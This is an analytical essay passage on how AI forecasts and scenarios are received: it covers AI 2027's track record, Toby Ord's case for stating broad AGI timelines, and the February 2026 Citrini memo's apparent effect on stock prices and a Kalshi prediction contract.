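- The largest numerical error concerned how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey that the team had chosen showed no increase, although the team suspects that this was a poor measure.

In the first year and a half that AI 2027 covers, events moved at three-quarters of the pace it predicted, which is a good result by the standards of AI forecasting. But its authors made that assessment themselves, and events have so far tested only the scenario's more ordinary predictions, such as those about coding tools and data centres. Those can come true without making it much more likely that AIs will acquire goals of their own or that a committee will ignore the warnings. The pace so far is also weak evidence about what happens after AI automates coding, when progress in the scenario becomes far faster.

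Kokotajlo uses the comparison as evidence for his own forecasts. He writes down a detailed course of events, waits, checks how well actual events have kept pace with it, and adjusts his dates. In the latest update, this led him to forecast the automation of coding one month earlier than the model did. The scenario informs his forecast without replacing it because he measures progress against the story's date, whereas the readers whose reactions worried the team took that date as the prediction.

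### Ord's proposal to state broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks naming any single year is a mistake. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he argued that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates, and that forecasters should tell policymakers how wide their ranges are. He expected trouble in 2027 because so many media outlets had reported AI 2027 as a precise prediction rather than an illustration.

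Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 as his example. In it, the most likely year for AGI was 2028, but the chance of AGI by then was only 27%, and the median was 2030. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for AI powerful enough to transform the world, had a median of 2038 and a range from 3 to 100 years.

Most people who hear "four years", Ord argues, will understand something like "between three and five". He would rather have a policymaker conclude that AGI could come next year or in six presidential terms. Dividing Kokotajlo's probabilities by presidential term makes the same point:

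| When AGI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current presidential term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would be unprepared in 65% of cases. Ord also warns officials against two misuses of a broad range of dates. One is picking whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, which may not happen until it is too late to do much.

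A broad range is harder to turn into a headline and doesn't expire at the end of a particular year, but it can lose information. In a discussion of his essay, Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters "can't rule out" the arrival of such AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. People also say they "can't rule out" very unlikely events, such as a meteor strike. Kokotajlo gave AGI more than a one-in-four chance of arriving before 2030, and an official who heard only Ord's sentence would probably guess a much lower figure. Giving the probabilities for a few periods, as in the table, avoids this problem, though nobody has tested whether officials remember them better than a single year.

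### Was this displacement?

Several newspapers used the date in AI 2027's story where they should have used its authors' forecasts. If the team's account of the articles is accurate, this is close to displacement. Kokotajlo thought no single year was more likely than 2027, but his median was later. That median was public, and the newspapers should have used it as his central forecast. There were warnings, but one of them was in a footnote, while the year was in the title.

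The case is less clear for ordinary readers, because no one measured what they believed before and after reading. Lifland's impression is that many moved in the right direction, towards thinking that AGI could come soon. A reader whose forecast moved from 2070 to 2045 has changed their mind a great deal without adopting the story's date. One who now expects AGI in 2027 has adopted a date earlier than either author's median, and far earlier than most members of the expert panels would accept. Visitor numbers don't show how many readers of each kind there were.

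No one can separate the effect of the story from that of other news either. AI systems improved rapidly in the same months, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, as the foreword points out. People who chose to read a long scenario about superhuman AI may also have already expected it to arrive soon.

Even the evidence about the newspapers is incomplete, because the team listed articles it thought contained mistakes without counting those that reported the forecasts correctly. A researcher could measure how common the confusion was by collecting all the coverage of the January 2026 revision and recording which date each article gave as the original prediction. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, researchers could also look for commentators who call this a failed forecast. Those commentators will be mistaking the story's date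 for its authors' expectation, since even Kokotajlo thought at publication that AGI was more likely to come later.

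## The Citrini memo and the stock market in February 2026

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026) came out on Sunday, 22 February 2026. James van Geelen, who runs the investment newsletter Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote it as a financial memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. It reportedly drew more than 20 million views on X within about a day. While readers of AI 2027 could do little about its date except argue over it, many readers of the memo could respond by selling shares on Monday morning.

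OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the memo's preface, which calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". Van Geelen and Shah said they wanted to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely outcomes with large losses. But the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) said that the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, was "to drop 38%" by June 2028. The article itself said only that the economy "may" be caught in such a crisis.

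### How the memo gets from software to mortgages

The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) and Invezz between them give most of the causal chain:

1. AI agents become so good at coding that developers can quickly copy the main features of mid-priced software. Customers of companies such as Asana, Monday.com and Zapier demand lower prices or leave.
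2. ServiceNow, which sells software to large companies, reports slower growth and lays off staff. Other companies replace office workers with AI too.
3. The displaced professionals take worse-paid jobs, and wages stop growing. Consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of the US economy, weakens. GDP still looks healthy, because machines produce goods and services but don't buy any.
4. Companies that are selling less cut costs by investing in more AI, which leads to more layoffs.
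5. Credit fails. Private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, get into trouble, and the $13 trillion mortgage market comes under threat as well-paid borrowers lose their incomes.

In the Citrini memo's scenario, unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed were far less pessimistic, and their median forecast was for faster growth if AI progress is rapid.

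### Monday, 23 February

On the first trading day after the memo appeared, the S&P 500 fell 1%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%. Financial stocks fell 3.3% and software stocks 4.3%, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Among the companies that the memo presents as vulnerable, American Express fell about 7% and Mastercard nearly 6%.

Tariffs were also in the news. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. He announced a new 10% tariff the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. In his Associated Press report on the day's trading, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Choe (2026) attributed the falls to tariffs and investors' existing worries about AI, and didn't mention the memo.

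By contrast, Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, wrote that many shares named in the memo had tanked, and gave IBM, CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler as examples. At least two of these had another likely reason to fall:

| Shares | Change on 23 February | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13% | Anthropic was promoting AI that modernises programs in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers use |
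| CrowdStrike | −9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code |
| Blue Owl Capital | −3.4% | Existing worries about its loans to software companies |
| United Airlines | −5.2% | Heavy snow in the north-east |

Investors had been selling shares in companies that AI seemed likely to hurt for several weeks. On 12 February, ten days before the memo, this selling drove the S&P 500 down 1.6% (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). CrowdStrike had lost about 17% for the year before 23 February, the day after the memo, and ended that day down 25.3% for the year. The software company AppLovin fell 9.1% that day, after losing about 38% earlier in the year.

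The timing doesn't show whether the memo caused the sell-off either. Early on Monday morning, with the memo already public, S&P 500 futures were down only 0.22%, which Edwards (2026) attributed to tariffs in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up*. The index rose briefly after the market opened. Perhaps the memo took a few hours to spread among traders, or they cared more about something else.

### What an event study would need

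Economists use an *event study* to estimate how much a piece of news moved share prices. They work out how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from its actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share responds when the market does. If a company has an α of 0 and a β of 1.2, its shares should fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. If they fall 7% instead, the abnormal return is −5.8%. Subtracting the expected return removes the effect of tariffs on the whole market, but the remaining 5.8% fall still includes the effect of any other news about the company and its industry.

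To attribute the fall to the memo, researchers would have to compare the companies it named with similar ones it didn't, excluding any company that had news of its own. Minute-by-minute prices would show whether the named companies fell as the memo spread. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison for earlier days in February, because falls of this size may have been common among software shares that month. Even then, they could underestimate the memo's effect if it frightened investors away from whole industries, since the comparison companies would have fallen too.

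Nobody appears to have published a study like this about the memo. The closest is in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which measures how the share prices of 31 companies responded to Anthropic's announcements about COBOL. Its main window, 23 to 25 February, includes the first trading day after the memo. Over those three days, shares in eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems fell 6.4% relative to a group of seven large software and infrastructure companies. Shares in sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies fell 2.6% relative to the same group.

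These results can't separate the effect of the memo from that of the COBOL news, because both could have affected some of the companies' shares. American Express is one of the 16 financial companies. ServiceNow, whose layoffs help to start the crisis in the memo, is in the study's benchmark group. If the memo lowered the benchmark, the other companies' relative losses would look too small. The COBOL news still seems to have mattered, since shares in the companies that earn money from old systems fell most. But the evidence is weak, because the standard errors don't account for how similar companies' shares tend to move together.

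### Fiction taken for a forecast, or a neglected risk

Traders may have treated a piece of fiction as a forecast, which would be displacement with real money at stake. They may instead have learned from the memo about a risk they had neglected, and sensibly raised its probability.

The size of the fall is evidence that traders did not generally adopt the memo's scenario as their base case. If the scenario would leave the S&P 500 38% lower than it would otherwise be, and the memo caused all of Monday's 1% fall, the market's implied probability of the scenario would have risen by 1 ÷ 38, or about 2.6 percentage points. Shares would have fallen much further if traders had generally adopted it. A few traders may still have done so, but the average would not show this.

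A rise of 2.6 points could still be an overreaction. The memo named companies and gave dates for events, which made the events easy to picture, and people tend to judge such events more likely. Investors were already aware of AI's threat to software companies and had been selling their shares for weeks. If the memo drew attention to a neglected risk, it was probably the one later in the scenario, that layoffs among well-paid workers would hurt payment companies and mortgage lenders. The fall in American Express and Mastercard shares fits this explanation, but it doesn't show whether the new prices were more accurate.

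Traders may also have sold without changing their minds about AI. Someone who thinks the memo is nonsense but expects others to panic can profit by selling first. In a roundup of responses compiled by the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, the commentator Rupak Ghose asks whether the "Citrini effect", in which one newsletter makes stocks fall across an industry, is now a bigger risk to markets than AI itself.

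Later prices could have helped to distinguish the explanations, since share prices should recover if investors had panicked over fiction but stay lower if they had justifiably revised their probabilities. But other news soon followed. The war with Iran began on 28 February. On 5 March, Anthropic published research on AI and jobs, and shares of the financial companies in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* fell 3.1% relative to the software group over the surrounding three days, slightly more than in the days after the memo. Shares of the companies that service old systems hardly moved relative to the software group. In the spring, the price of a contract on a US recession in 2026 dropped from 36.9% to 27.7% within days, which Kalshi (2026) tentatively linked to Trump's remarks about ending the war. After such events, we can learn little about the memo from whether share prices stayed down or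 quickly recovered.

### Citadel Securities and the economic objections

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, answered on 24 February with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Its title reuses the memo's but dates the crisis to 2026. Fortune (2026) called the memo "financial fiction" and said that Citadel had swiftly dismantled it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the memo as speculative fiction but thought the spiral did not follow, because prices would fall as fast as wages and the government could limit the damage. He also objected that AI as capable as the memo assumes would probably lead to superintelligence, which would matter far more than a recession. The economist Marco Annunziata compared the memo to *War of the Worlds* and thought investors were actually afraid that AI would pay off too slowly to justify the money going into it.

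Mowshowitz's point about prices is a strong objection to the step from lower wages to lower spending. If pay and prices both fall by 20%, workers can buy as much as before. But debts don't fall with prices. A household that earns $10,000 a month and pays $3,000 of it on a mortgage has $7,000 left. After a 20% pay cut it has $5,000 left, which at the lower prices buys what $6,250 used to buy, about 11% less than before. A household that loses all its income may default. So the credit part of the memo could hold even if prices fell, at least if the government did nothing.

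Government action is therefore the harder objection to answer. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, and Congress could send money to households, as it did during the pandemic. The memo's spiral depends on such measures being too small or too late, which is a claim about politics as much as about AI. The spiral also depends on what happens to the money companies save on wages. If they or their shareholders spend it or invest it in new projects, total demand need not fall, although the money goes to different people.

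Both sides had money at stake. Shah invests in AI and once worked as an analyst at Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*, and Citrini Research gains readers when a memo goes viral. Citadel Securities makes its money from trading. It isn't obvious which outcome either side should have wanted, since an AI investor may prefer rising share prices and a trading firm can earn more when markets are volatile. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they don't show who was right.

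### A contract on the scenario

Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, soon listed one on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen. Each contract pays $1 if the scenario happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. According to Kalshi's own article, the implied probability rose from around 10% at first to more than 30% in March, by which time traders had exchanged over $14 million.

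Kalshi wrote five conditions for its contract because a story alone can't settle a bet. The contract pays out if official figures or other published data meet any three of them.

| | The memo | The contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI replaces office workers | Any cause |
| Unemployment | 10.2% | Above 10% in any month |
| S&P 500 | 38% below its peak | More than 30% below its level when the contract was issued |
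| Housing | A threat to the whole mortgage market | Prices down more than 10% in a year in any one of six cities |
| Workers' share of national income | Falls as machines replace people | Below 50% in any quarter |
| Consumer prices | A deflationary spiral | Lower than a year earlier in any month |

The contract can therefore pay out even if AI isn't the cause. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the S&P 500 lost more than half its value, house prices in Phoenix collapsed and consumer prices fell below their level of a year earlier. A repeat would meet three conditions, which don't have to hold at the same time, and would count as the Citrini scenario.

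The contract could also fail to pay when it should. It would pay nothing if AI caused mass unemployment and pushed workers' share of income below 50% while stocks, house prices and consumer prices kept rising. Even the crash in the memo might not meet the test for stocks, because if the S&P 500 first rose by more than about 13%, a 38% fall from that peak would leave it less than 30% below its starting level. The rules, as given in Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, also count only figures published before July 2028, so June 2028's unemployment rate would normally come too late.

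The 30% price is a forecast of a severe economic downturn, roughly defined, and doesn't show how much of that probability comes from AI. Kalshi's article nevertheless reports it as the chance of the scenario "happening" and suggests that the threat is more plausible than some people think.

The price should be read with caution even as a forecast of a downturn. It was 29% in mid-June, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), an automated analysis that gives two different opening dates for the contract. Only $876 had been traded in the previous 24 hours. Someone who thought the true probability was 20% could bet against the scenario for about 70 cents and expect to get back 80 cents on average. But that return is only about 7% a year before fees, and the bettor could lose all the money, which is tied up until 2028. Ten-year US government bonds had been paying about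 4% in February with almost no risk of default, so few traders had much reason to correct the price even if it was ten points too high.

Separate contracts on the five conditions would be more informative. If the price of the contract on a low workers' share of income rose while the price of the contract on a stock market crash stayed the same, that would suggest traders expected AI to replace workers without the collapse that follows in the memo.
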